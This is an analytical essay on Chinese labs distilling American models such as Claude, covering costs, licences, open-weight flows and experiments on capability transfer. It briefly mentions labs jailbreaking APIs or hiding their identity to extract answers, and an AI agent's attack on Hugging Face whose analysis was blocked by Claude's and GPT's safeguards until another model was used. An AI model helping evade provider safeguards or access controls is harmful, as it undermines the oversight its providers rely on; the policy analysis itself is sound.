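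This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A lab can't use a unit test to check whether a legal memo is sound. Lambert expects Anthropic and OpenAI to pull ahead in law, healthcare and finance, because he doesn't see Chinese labs paying for the expert data.

Solutions written by people may also teach a student model less than another model's traces do, since experts tend to leave out their false starts and checks. When Griot and colleagues shortened traces to about a tenth of their length, the traces kept only 40% to 60% of the benefit that full traces had over bare answers. If experts' solutions work like shortened traces, they would replace about half of the benefit a lab loses without full traces. This is a guess, because Griot and colleagues did not train on human solutions.

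Chinese labs can also learn from one another. SWE-Master used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 as teachers, and no American company can cut off access to those models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that Claude was an unusually good teacher for work with tools, but he expected it to stand out less within months, as had already happened in mathematics. However, the Chinese teachers may owe some of their own skill to American models' answers, so after a cutoff they would still be useful but might improve more slowly.

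### How temporary is temporary?

Xu does not say how long the setback would last, and the best clue is an anecdote Shao heard from a researcher at a Beijing lab. The researcher said American labs pay tens of millions of dollars or more for an unusual dataset, under a contract that gives them exclusive use. Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one researcher's account, and Washington could presumably restrict American vendors' sales too, but the account suggests a delay of months rather than years.

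Producing new data need not take much longer. Two thousand experts working 40 hours a week could put in 800,000 hours in ten weeks. Finding the experts and checking their work would probably take longer than the writing, given what the labs say about the quality of Chinese vendors.

Money is a bigger problem, especially for the independent labs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined. A lab that replaces Claude's answers with its own model's attempts needs chips to generate them, and it is already short of chips. Z.AI's reported trouble with GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on better defences against distillation, looks like the kind of setback Xu had in mind.

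Xu is probably right that the labs would recover, but a lab that loses six months and then improves at the same speed as its American rivals stays six months further behind. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. A six-month loss would widen that gap to about fourteen months, which American officials would welcome. Distillation can therefore be worth stopping even if the labs could replace it in the long run.

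### Lambert's objection to "distillation attack"

In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert calls "distillation attack" a "horrible term". The term covers both training on a model's outputs, which is standard practice, and jailbreaking an API or lying about who you are to get more out of it. Lambert wants American companies to stop the second, and would call it jailbreaking or abuse.

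Lambert told Shao that the biggest unknown is how many Chinese labs hack APIs and how many just pay and use them as intended. He has little sympathy for Anthropic when a lab does the latter, even if the lab is building a competitor, though he accepts that Anthropic may ban that lab. But Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so even a lab that never jailbreaks Claude has to hide its identity or buy access from someone who hides theirs.

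The term is harder to apply to other developers' models. Lambert gives the example of a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. Its developers might use GPT to produce the first batch of training examples, use the small model to convert a huge number of documents, and then train a new model from scratch on the result. It is hard to say whether the new model is distilled from GPT. Such pipelines are not unusual. Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute's Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones.

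American providers have rarely enforced their ban on training competing models. Academics worried about the ban in 2022 and 2023 but mostly stopped because nobody took action against small developers. Lambert fears that new rules against distillation would revive that worry, this time with government backing. He sees a vague legal risk for anyone who builds on a Chinese open-weight model whose developer distilled from Claude, though he does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with such risks, while a university group may stop using the model. Lambert thinks an American replacement would take at least six months to build and win over users. Chinese labs would probably keep distilling despite the rules.

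### What officials have said about legitimate distillation

The government replies that it objects only to the abuse of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", and the White House memorandum, NSTM-4, also accepts legitimate distillation. Even Cheung, who studies how the Chinese military uses the technique, calls it good for competition because it helps developers with fewer resources.

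This answers the simplest version of Lambert's worry, that officials will mistake the whole technique for a crime, but it does not settle where they will draw the line. According to Axios, the administration treats small-scale or authorized distillation as normal, and treats industrial-scale distillation through false accounts, evasive access or violations of a company's terms as theft. An American university could open an account in its own name, collect a million answers from Claude and publish a model trained on them without deceiving anyone. It might still break Anthropic's terms, and a million answers is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A rule based on scale and breach of terms might therefore cover the university, though one that required deception would not.

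The three security agencies do not keep to the distinction in their own advisory, which lists the open-weight GPT-oss-20b under malicious distillation. This gives a cautious university lawyer some reason to worry about how other officials would apply a new law.

Lambert's fear for open models also has some basis. In NSTM-4, Kratsios wrote that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious exploitation, according to the Washington Examiner. That puts Kimi and DeepSeek under suspicion, along with the Americans who build on them. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, 2026) describes a House bill that would authorize sanctions against the distillers, and the bill could add to the uncertainty. But Axios reports that the administration supports open-weight models and may want a way to punish Chinese labs without broadly restricting them. The harm to American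 researchers is still mostly a prediction, and careful drafting could prevent much of it.

### The charge of double standards

Many people find it hard to sympathize with American AI companies because these companies trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. The companies have also learned from one another. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill each other and, when pressed for a yes or no, said "Partly", as Interconnects recounts. The US agencies list xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, so DeepSeek may have learned indirectly from OpenAI. China's Commerce Ministry accuses many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese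 examples* (2026).

The charge is strongest as an objection to the word "theft". If a company may learn from a novelist's sentences without permission, it is hard to see why another company may not learn from Claude's. The American companies can answer that their customers agreed to a contract, whereas most people who write web pages never made one with them. That difference is real, but it makes distillation a breach of contract rather than the theft of something the provider owns. The comparison with data vendors is weaker, because the experts who write for Scale or Mercor agree to the work and get paid.

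The technology analyst Ben Thompson proposes removing the double standard by law. Congress would declare that collecting training data is fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies (Willison, 2026). This would protect the academics and small developers Lambert worries about. Anthropic could still refuse Chinese customers, but if American developers were free to publish large collections of Claude's answers, Chinese labs could download them without false accounts.

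The charge is irrelevant to how much the labs gained or whether the Chinese military benefits. Someone who thinks Anthropic wronged authors can also think, without contradiction, that the US government should stop Chinese labs from getting Claude's answers.

### Should the United States let some of it continue?

Xu also suggests that allowing some distillation may be useful for keeping a rival behind. The reasoning is that a student model can't become more capable than its teacher, so a lab that relies on American models' answers will always trail them. Lambert relays the idea in *The distillation panic* and adds that a lab that depends on distillation may never learn the techniques it needs to take the lead. He compares this to the dispute over selling advanced chips to China, where a ban may encourage China to develop its own.

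This view has some merit. Cheap answers from American models compete with Chinese data vendors as cheap imports compete with a local industry, and may be one reason the vendors are so weak. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers gave a similar warning about dependence.

But student models can overtake their teachers, as Claude Sonnet once overtook Opus. A student later trained with RL is no longer limited to what it learned from its teacher. Interconnects credits the Chinese labs with excellent RL systems, so distillation has evidently not stopped them from learning the harder techniques. Xu partly concedes the point, writing that hardworking students end up ahead whether or not the teacher keeps teaching, because people still do the work of building the models.

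Tolerating distillation would also give military users the small, specialised tools they want today in exchange for an uncertain advantage later. And if a data industry is as easy to build as Xu says, Chinese labs can build one whenever they decide to, so the United States gains little by delaying that.

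## The view that capability also flows back to the United States

American companies already build on models that distillation allegedly helped to create. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that the borrowing goes both ways, since prominent US developers now base products on Chinese open-weight models.

People who call this relationship reciprocal could mean that developers in each country can buy the other country's services, are allowed to train on its outputs, publish their own weights and methods, or gain as much as they give. Whether they are right depends on which of these they mean.

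### Who may buy and who may train

Chinese labs sell their models to foreigners. In *Open models recap*, Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Lambert about subscribing to Moonshot's $200 plan around the day after Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't sell their models in mainland China, and Chinese rules would make it hard for them to do so. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover any service offered to the public there. Providers whose services could sway public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures exempt companies that use a model internally without offering it to the public, so a Chinese lab that buys Claude's answers through a reseller is breaking Anthropic's rules but not the Chinese measures.

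Permission to train depends more on how a developer releases its model than on anyone's nationality. The American companies' ban on training competing models applies to a start-up in San Francisco as much as to a lab in Beijing. A Chinese lab can train on GPT-oss, which OpenAI published, without breaking any such ban. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and when it released R1 it said that others could distill from the model. MiniMax also allowed training in an older licence, provided that any resulting model offered to others had a name beginning with "MiniMax".

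A Chinese model offered as a service can come with the kind of ban on distillation that US companies use. Databricks, a US company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to train or distill competing models on the outputs. The terms are looser for companies that download the weights, but Moonshot AI has been tightening those too. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the July 2025 licence for K2 was the MIT licence plus one paragraph, which required very large businesses to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. For K3, Moonshot added a condition that any company with a "Model as a Service" business and revenue above $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement before it uses the model for any commercial purpose.

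Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Read literally, the clause also covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they all sell access to models. They would need Moonshot's agreement before using K3 to generate training data for a commercial product, while a start-up that doesn't sell access to models would not.

### What American companies have built on Kimi

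Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. The company released it on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

Inkling needed examples to imitate before it could learn much from RL. Thinking Machines got them from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", and says this stage took a small fraction of the computing power used after pretraining. Most of the computing power used after pretraining went into RL, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

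Kimi's contribution could still have been important despite the small fraction, because imitation always takes much less compute than RL and can determine whether RL works at all. Dismissing Kimi's contribution to Inkling on this ground would also mean dismissing Claude's alleged contribution to Kimi.

In Thinking Machines' own comparison, Inkling roughly matched or beat K2.5. It scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.8% for K2.5, and 63.8% against 51.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. But K2.5 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when both models could use tools. Inkling also refused more harmful requests, scoring 78.0% against 54.1% on the FORTRESS test, so it evidently did not pick up Kimi's weaker safeguards. Nobody has published results for an Inkling trained without Kimi's examples, so it is unclear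 how much the examples contributed to these scores.

Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, went further and used Kimi's weights. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on mostly code, and then applied RL in copies of the environment its customers use. Cursor describes the result, Composer 2, as comparable to state-of-the-art systems on public programming tests and cheaper to run.

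Cursor confirmed where the model came from only after users noticed references to Kimi and asked, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, using Moonshot's base saved Cursor computing equal to about a third of what it paid for. The real saving was probably larger, because pretraining a model with a trillion weights also takes data, experienced staff and some failed runs.

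Cursor used a second Chinese model, a Qwen model much smaller than Kimi, to test whether more pretraining on code would lead to better results after RL. Running the test several times on Kimi would have been very expensive. Cursor gave the Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by the same RL, and the versions that predicted code better also earned more reward. Lambert says much language-model research is now designed around small Qwen models, so researchers already know how they behave.

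Some Americans simply use the models. Brand told Lambert that when Hugging Face, the New York company that hosts many of the world's open models, wanted to analyse an AI agent's attack on its systems in July, the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the work. It turned to Z.AI's GLM, which was less capable but allowed the analysis. GLM was useful to Hugging Face even though the company learned nothing from it about building models.

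*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, says most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere, though it offers this only as an impression. It also cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The Qwen data is more precise, but it counts adaptations rather than use and isn't limited to the United States. Lambert says Google's open Gemma models are matching Qwen's in adoption.

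### Methods published in China

Inkling also borrows from DeepSeek's published research. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Thinking Machines says the design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Each of these layers has 256 experts from which the router picks six for each token, plus two that every token uses. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek addressed this by slightly raising or lowering each expert's score depending on how heavily it has been used, and Inkling does the same. An American developer can take this method from DeepSeek's paper without running any Chinese model.

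Composer 2's RL adapts another DeepSeek method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO compares an attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar{R}$, much as SWE-Master does, but also divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{s}$$

Cursor dropped the division. Suppose three attempts at a bug earn 1.00 and a fourth earns 0.98 because its code works but is a little clumsy. With the division, the formula gives the first three an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth −1.73. These advantages would be the same if the fourth had failed and earned 0, so training would penalize clumsy code as harshly as broken code. Cursor also removed an adjustment for length, following a later version called Dr. GRPO.

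The clearest recent case of a training method moving from China to the United States is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and Nvidia use to combine separate experts into one model. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces it to MiMo Flash V2, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in January 2026. Xiaomi trained about six specialists, and the specialist $q_{d(x)}$ for each request's field scored the student $p$:

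$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\,\|\,q_{d(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\big)$$

Developers had found that a single RL run on mathematics, programming and other tasks eventually improved some skills while weakening others. With this method, separate teams can train specialist models in parallel and then combine them. DeepSeek used it for V4 in April, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. Nvidia ran the process twice, improving the teacher models in between.

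This method needs the teacher model's probabilities, which a text-only API doesn't provide but a developer can compute from open weights. Chinese labs that publish weights therefore give Americans more access to their models than a distiller can buy from Anthropic, though the Chinese models are weaker.

Ideas had been moving in both directions long before this. Xiaomi built on a method called on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines had recommended in an article that cited results from Alibaba's Qwen team. Chinese labs also learned from InstructGPT, the recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for training a model to follow instructions. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 before DeepSeek released R1, but of the two companies, only DeepSeek explained how to train such a model. Interconnects describes the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model from June 2026, as close to R1's. The resemblance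 does not prove that Microsoft copied DeepSeek, and leading US labs may have been using similar methods in secret. American developers without access to those labs' methods have the most to learn from Chinese papers.

Some Chinese releases are of little use in the United States. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips. The code mainly helps companies that use those chips, and American developers mostly run their models on Nvidia's or Google's.

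### Which Chinese models are open

Thinking Machines' comparison from July lists Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of the larger Kimi K3 on 27 July. In September DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, which Peng (2026) calls its new flagship in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*. Given DeepSeek's usual practice, that model is probably open-weight too. Tencent used to bar anyone in the European Union, Britain or South Korea from using its Hunyuan models, but Brand says it released the latest one under the Apache licence.

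Alibaba publishes many small Qwen models but has kept some of its strongest ones closed, including Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus, which handles sound and images. In July it announced that its next big model would be open, which Lambert called a big change. ByteDance has generally kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed.

Moonshot has a practical reason to publish K3's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company ran out of computing capacity within days of launching K3 and had to stop accepting subscriptions. Once it published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own computers. Willison found seven providers on the model marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot could therefore reach customers it didn't have the chips to serve,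 and its licence lets it negotiate payment from the larger hosts.

DeepSeek may start to withhold its best models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the company published a policy of approving a model's online service separately from the release of its weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

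A model that is weaker than the best open one in an area faces only the standard checks. One that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after showing that the remaining risk is safely below its limits. DeepSeek will test models without the filters its own service uses, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

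The strictest rules would therefore apply just as DeepSeek caught up with the Americans. Skill at finding and exploiting software bugs overlaps heavily with skill at programming, so these rules could hold back the models that American software companies most want. But the lower threshold moves, so if Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval may need only the standard checks. Liu (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management and teams, with outside experts joining when needed. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when money is at stake.

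The Chinese government could also restrict releases. In July, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, and many people took this as a commitment to open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models but have announced no final policy.

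Washington could stop the flow first by putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which the administration has considered. According to Axios, a listing would effectively cut off American access to the labs' models without a licence. In either case, a company like Cursor could keep using the weights it had already downloaded but would have to find its next base model elsewhere.

### What the leading American labs gain

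The American companies that benefit from Chinese models are mostly not the ones complaining about distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models of their own to use as teachers. They can read Chinese papers, but neither has said publicly that it trains on Chinese models' outputs. The Commerce Ministry's claim that many American companies distill Chinese models seems to be true of Thinking Machines and Nvidia, which had permission to do so.

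A weaker model can be as good a teacher as a stronger one. Lambert says the best open dataset of reasoning traces still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, and that many people have tried to improve results by using a stronger teacher's traces instead. This often fails, and nobody understands why. A leading US lab might therefore learn something from a weaker Chinese model, and Claude's answers might be less useful to a Chinese lab than you would expect from its test scores. Still, OpenAI has little reason to look for Chinese teacher models when it can choose among its own, whose probabilities and full reasoning traces it can already see.

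The leading labs also lose business. Webster writes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competing models that customers can run and modify on their own, and Axios reports that US companies increasingly choose these models.

Whether the United States gains as much as it gives therefore depends on whose gains count. Suppose that the best American model scores 100 on some test, the best Chinese model 90 and an American start-up's model 80. Training on the American model's answers raises the Chinese model's score to 94. Its developer then publishes the improved model, and the start-up uses it to raise its own model's score to 92. The start-up has gained 12 points and the Chinese lab 4, but the American lead has shrunk from 10 points to 6. This is a good result if the goal is for many American companies to have capable models, but a bad one if the goal is to preserve the lead.

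### The loop through open weights

Sequoia Capital describes a loop in which Chinese labs allegedly extract answers from American models, train their own models on them, and publish those models, which American companies can then learn from. Moonshot's Kimi models may be an example. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling using outputs from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. If K2.5's training data included Claude's answers, Inkling learned indirectly from Claude. Nobody has shown that the data included them, and Inkling would also have learned from Moonshot's own work.

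| Step | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab collects Claude's answers | The lab, which gets cheap training data; the resellers | Anthropic, which may receive some fees but loses part of its lead |
| The lab publishes its model's weights | Anyone who can run or adapt the model; the lab, which gets users it could not serve | Companies that sell access to closed models; rival developers of open models |
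| An American company trains on the model or its outputs | The company and its customers | Anthropic and OpenAI, if customers leave them for the new product |

Thinking Machines would have needed Anthropic's permission to train a competing general-purpose model on Claude's answers. But Anthropic's terms bind its own customers, and a company that downloads Moonshot's Kimi has not agreed to anything about the answers Moonshot allegedly collected. An American start-up that follows Anthropic's terms can therefore learn from Claude only indirectly, through a model from a lab accused of violating them.

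American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, use Chinese models as teachers and also compete with them for users. Lambert has heard from several people training models in the United States that Chinese models are hard to beat even on companies' private tests.

If the Chinese labs had obeyed the terms, Kimi and the American products that depend on it would probably be somewhat weaker. Cursor could still have built on Kimi, because Moonshot would still have published it. If Moonshot had kept K2.5 closed, Cursor would have needed another base model, whether or not Moonshot had distilled from Claude.

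Openness by itself favours the United States, because Chinese companies publish several of their best models and the leading American companies do not. The United States is at a disadvantage mainly because it is ahead, so Chinese labs have more to learn from American models than American labs have to learn from Chinese ones. This would be true even if both countries published everything and nobody broke any rules. American labs keep their models closed partly to protect their lead, and unauthorized distillation gets around some of that protection. Being behind may also encourage a lab to publish its models, because an open model can win customers who would otherwise buy a better closed one.

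Sequoia Capital proposes that American labs sell approved Western companies the right to train on their outputs, so that these companies need not acquire the same capability through Chinese models. The right might take effect some time after each model's release and exclude the most dangerous biological and hacking abilities. If too few labs took part voluntarily, the government could make participation a condition of large AI contracts. Sequoia funds start-ups that could benefit from the scheme, but the proposal does address the real oddity that American companies may learn freely from Kimi and not from Claude.

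The obstacle is that Anthropic and OpenAI would be selling distillation access to their competitors, and would presumably charge a lot for it. Start-ups might keep using Chinese models because they are free. Sequoia would also let buyers publish the models they train, making those models available to Chinese labs too.

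## How much capability passes through an API

If a student model learned only a little from a stronger model's answers, American developers would have little to fear from distillation and little reason to sell licences for it. The developers have counted how many answers went out, but nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much those answers improved any model. Outsiders have to estimate the improvement from the alleged number of answers, experiments on smaller models, and what they know about how labs train models.

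### From exchanges to training data

Anthropic has published the number of exchanges but not their length. In February Interconnects assumed that each one contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax, this gives

$$16.4\text{ million}\times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion} \qquad\text{to}\qquad 16.4\text{ million}\times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion}$$

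or roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Lambert, who made the estimate, had helped to train Olmo 3, an open model whose SFT set contained 20 billion tokens, and thought that a set ten times as large would have been very reasonable. On his assumption, the two Chinese labs could have filled such a set with Claude's answers.

However, Claude may have written only a small part of those tokens. When a model works on a program step by step, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a task takes 30 requests and starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. Each step adds 500 tokens from Claude and 1,000 from the computer's reply. The tokens passing through the API then come to

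$$\sum_{k=0}^{29}(2{,}000+1{,}500k)+30\times 500 = 712{,}500+15{,}000 = 727{,}500$$

That is about 24,000 per exchange, near the top of Lambert's range. But the finished conversation is only 47,000 tokens long, and Claude wrote 15,000 of them. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like the ones in this conversation, they would contain about 8 billion tokens of Claude's writing, less than half of Olmo 3's set. If they were single questions with very long answers, they could contain 50 times as much. Anthropic says both labs wanted coding and tool use, so the low figure may be closer.

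Even 8 billion tokens would be plenty for SFT. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size of an SFT set at around a million prompts with good answers. MiniMax alone allegedly had 13 million exchanges, so it could have discarded most of them and still had enough. Labs also use many tokens to produce a few good ones, for instance by having a strong model clean up data they already own. The number of exchanges is therefore a better measure of a lab's effort than of the capability it gained.

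The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February look minor by comparison. Interconnects describes them as probably the work of a small team and only a small part of what a substantive experiment would need. It expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4. They amount to about 15% of an ordinary SFT set, and DeepSeek divided them among reasoning examples, grades and rewritten political answers, which would not have made a model more capable. At the exchange lengths Lambert gives, they would total 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, though grades are usually much shorter. Epoch AI puts the set that DeepSeek made with R1 to train smaller models at around 4 billion tokens. A small set can still teach a narrow skill, and Anthropic may have missed some of the traffic, but DeepSeek can't have built V4 on the exchanges Anthropic counted.

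### The price of the Alibaba campaign

The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, meaning reasoning over tasks with many steps. CyberScoop later reported that the operators were collecting answers from Claude Opus models. Vector Engineering Lab's *Claude Fable* lists Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in June 2026, when the campaign ended. The table applies these prices to three guesses at a typical exchange, the last of which is the step-by-step coding task above. It also prices the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September.

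| Typical exchange | Price of one | 28.8 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens in, 8,000 out | $0.21 | $6.0 million | $32 million |
| 5,000 tokens in, 20,000 out | $0.53 | $15 million | $79 million |
| 23,750 tokens in, 500 out | $0.13 | $3.8 million | $20 million |

The operators probably paid less, because resellers undercut the official price and Anthropic discounts text that a customer sends repeatedly. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, has a list price twice as high, but Anthropic released it four days after the campaign in the letter ended.

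Distilling from Chinese models would have been cheaper. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, Z.AI's model, and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4. In the table's first row, Claude writes about 230 billion tokens, which would cost $5.8 million from Opus, $1 million from GLM-5.2 and $200,000 from DeepSeek. Whoever ran the campaign evidently expected something from Claude that cheaper models would not provide. But Alibaba could easily afford an extra $5 million, so the advantage it expected may have been small.

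### What experiments have measured

DeepSeek made the best-known direct comparison between imitation and RL in its original R1 paper of January 2025. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any RL, and gave another copy more than 10,000 steps of RL instead. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the copy that imitated R1 scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, they scored 62.1% and 55.0%. R1 itself scored 79.8% and 71.5%. Imitation brought a much smaller model most of the way to R1's scores and cost far less than RL.

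The result is old, however, and it overstates what distillation through an API can achieve, because the student models learned from R1's complete reasoning traces, whereas American providers now hide or summarize theirs. Epoch AI writes in a footnote that DeepSeek also used R1's probabilities, which would make the comparison even less relevant, but the R1 paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text.

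Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power such gains are worth. To match the R1-trained Qwen models without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude more on MATH, an easier mathematics test. Epoch distrusts the method because its results vary so much between tests. It guesses that, across a wide range of tests, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not close it. Part of its evidence is GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5. GPT-5 mini plausibly has several times fewer weights, yet people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. A Chinese lab should expect to do worse, because it has to buy answers, while OpenAI has GPT-5's weights.

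In the o1 study that AsiaOne describes, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME mathematics problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview, an early release of o1, and 21 for o1-mini, another OpenAI model. A lead of one problem means very little, but a university group had roughly matched o1-preview on this test within months of its release. The 10,750 bilingual examples in the Reuters account belonged to a separate test of whether the training helped outside mathematics, where the results were mixed.

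Gains on more practical tasks have been smaller. In Lù and Reddy's web-browsing experiment, training closed about half of the gap in success rate between the student and its teacher, Gemini 3 Pro:

$$\frac{41.5-31.0}{51.2-31.0} \approx 0.52$$

These experiments measure how much a student gains from having a strong teacher rather than none. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude would still have GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek, so the effect on the American lead depends on how much better a teacher Claude is than those models. Tests of different teachers suggest that it may not be much better, at least in mathematics and science.

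OpenThoughts, an academic project, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. Students learned more from QwQ-32B, an open Qwen model, than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. The final dataset, OpenThoughts 3, contains 1.2 million examples from QwQ. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 percentage points more than the same-sized model DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. OpenThoughts also used more questions and chose them more carefully, so the choice of teacher does not explain the whole difference.

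Lambert suspects that student models may learn best from text resembling what they saw earlier in training, which for many means text from Qwen models. He doesn't know whether Olmo would become smarter if he had Claude's full reasoning traces to train it on. On the same podcast, Brand said it's an open question how much more a student improves by learning from the latest Claude than from an open model two generations behind. He doubts that any Chinese lab will publish the answer, because the lab would have to explain how it got Claude's traces.

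The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that whether a provider hides its traces may matter more than which strong model wrote them. In the experiment by Griot, Scotti and Abraham, the Qwen student trained only on its teacher's answers scored 8 points lower than the one trained on full traces. A lab that gets only answers from Claude might do better with full traces from a weaker Chinese model.

### Does reinforcement learning make distillation less important?

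Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. A few years ago, he says, a lab could have come much closer to the frontier by imitating a million runs by the best model. Labs now get more of a model's ability from RL, where the model has to make its own attempts, and they use distillation mainly to give it a start in an unfamiliar field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could have an American model solve some similar problems, train on the solutions and then generate more data itself. Lambert thinks this might gain the lab a few months in that one field.

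Ben Thompson argues the opposite in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He writes that the advantage from distillation has grown over the past year because RL has become more important. He thinks Chinese labs can use American models as teachers instead of building RL environments (practice tasks with scoring) from scratch. Lambert took him to mean that the labs have Claude or GPT grade the student model's attempts during RL. He objected that this would be "insanely expensive" and slow, and perhaps no better than the labs using their own grader.

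The expense is not as great as Lambert suggests. Thinking Machines' Inkling made more than 30 million attempts during RL. Suppose that Fable 5 graded every one, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. At its list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the bill would be

$$30\text{ million}\times(\$0.20+\$0.025) = \$6.75\text{ million}$$

Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to Fortune, so it could pay that. Hiding the requests would be harder. Grading 30 million attempts in a month means sending a million requests a day to a company that is looking for this kind of traffic, and if Anthropic cut off the accounts halfway through, the training run would lose its grader. Lambert is also right about speed, because chips sit idle while they wait for grades.

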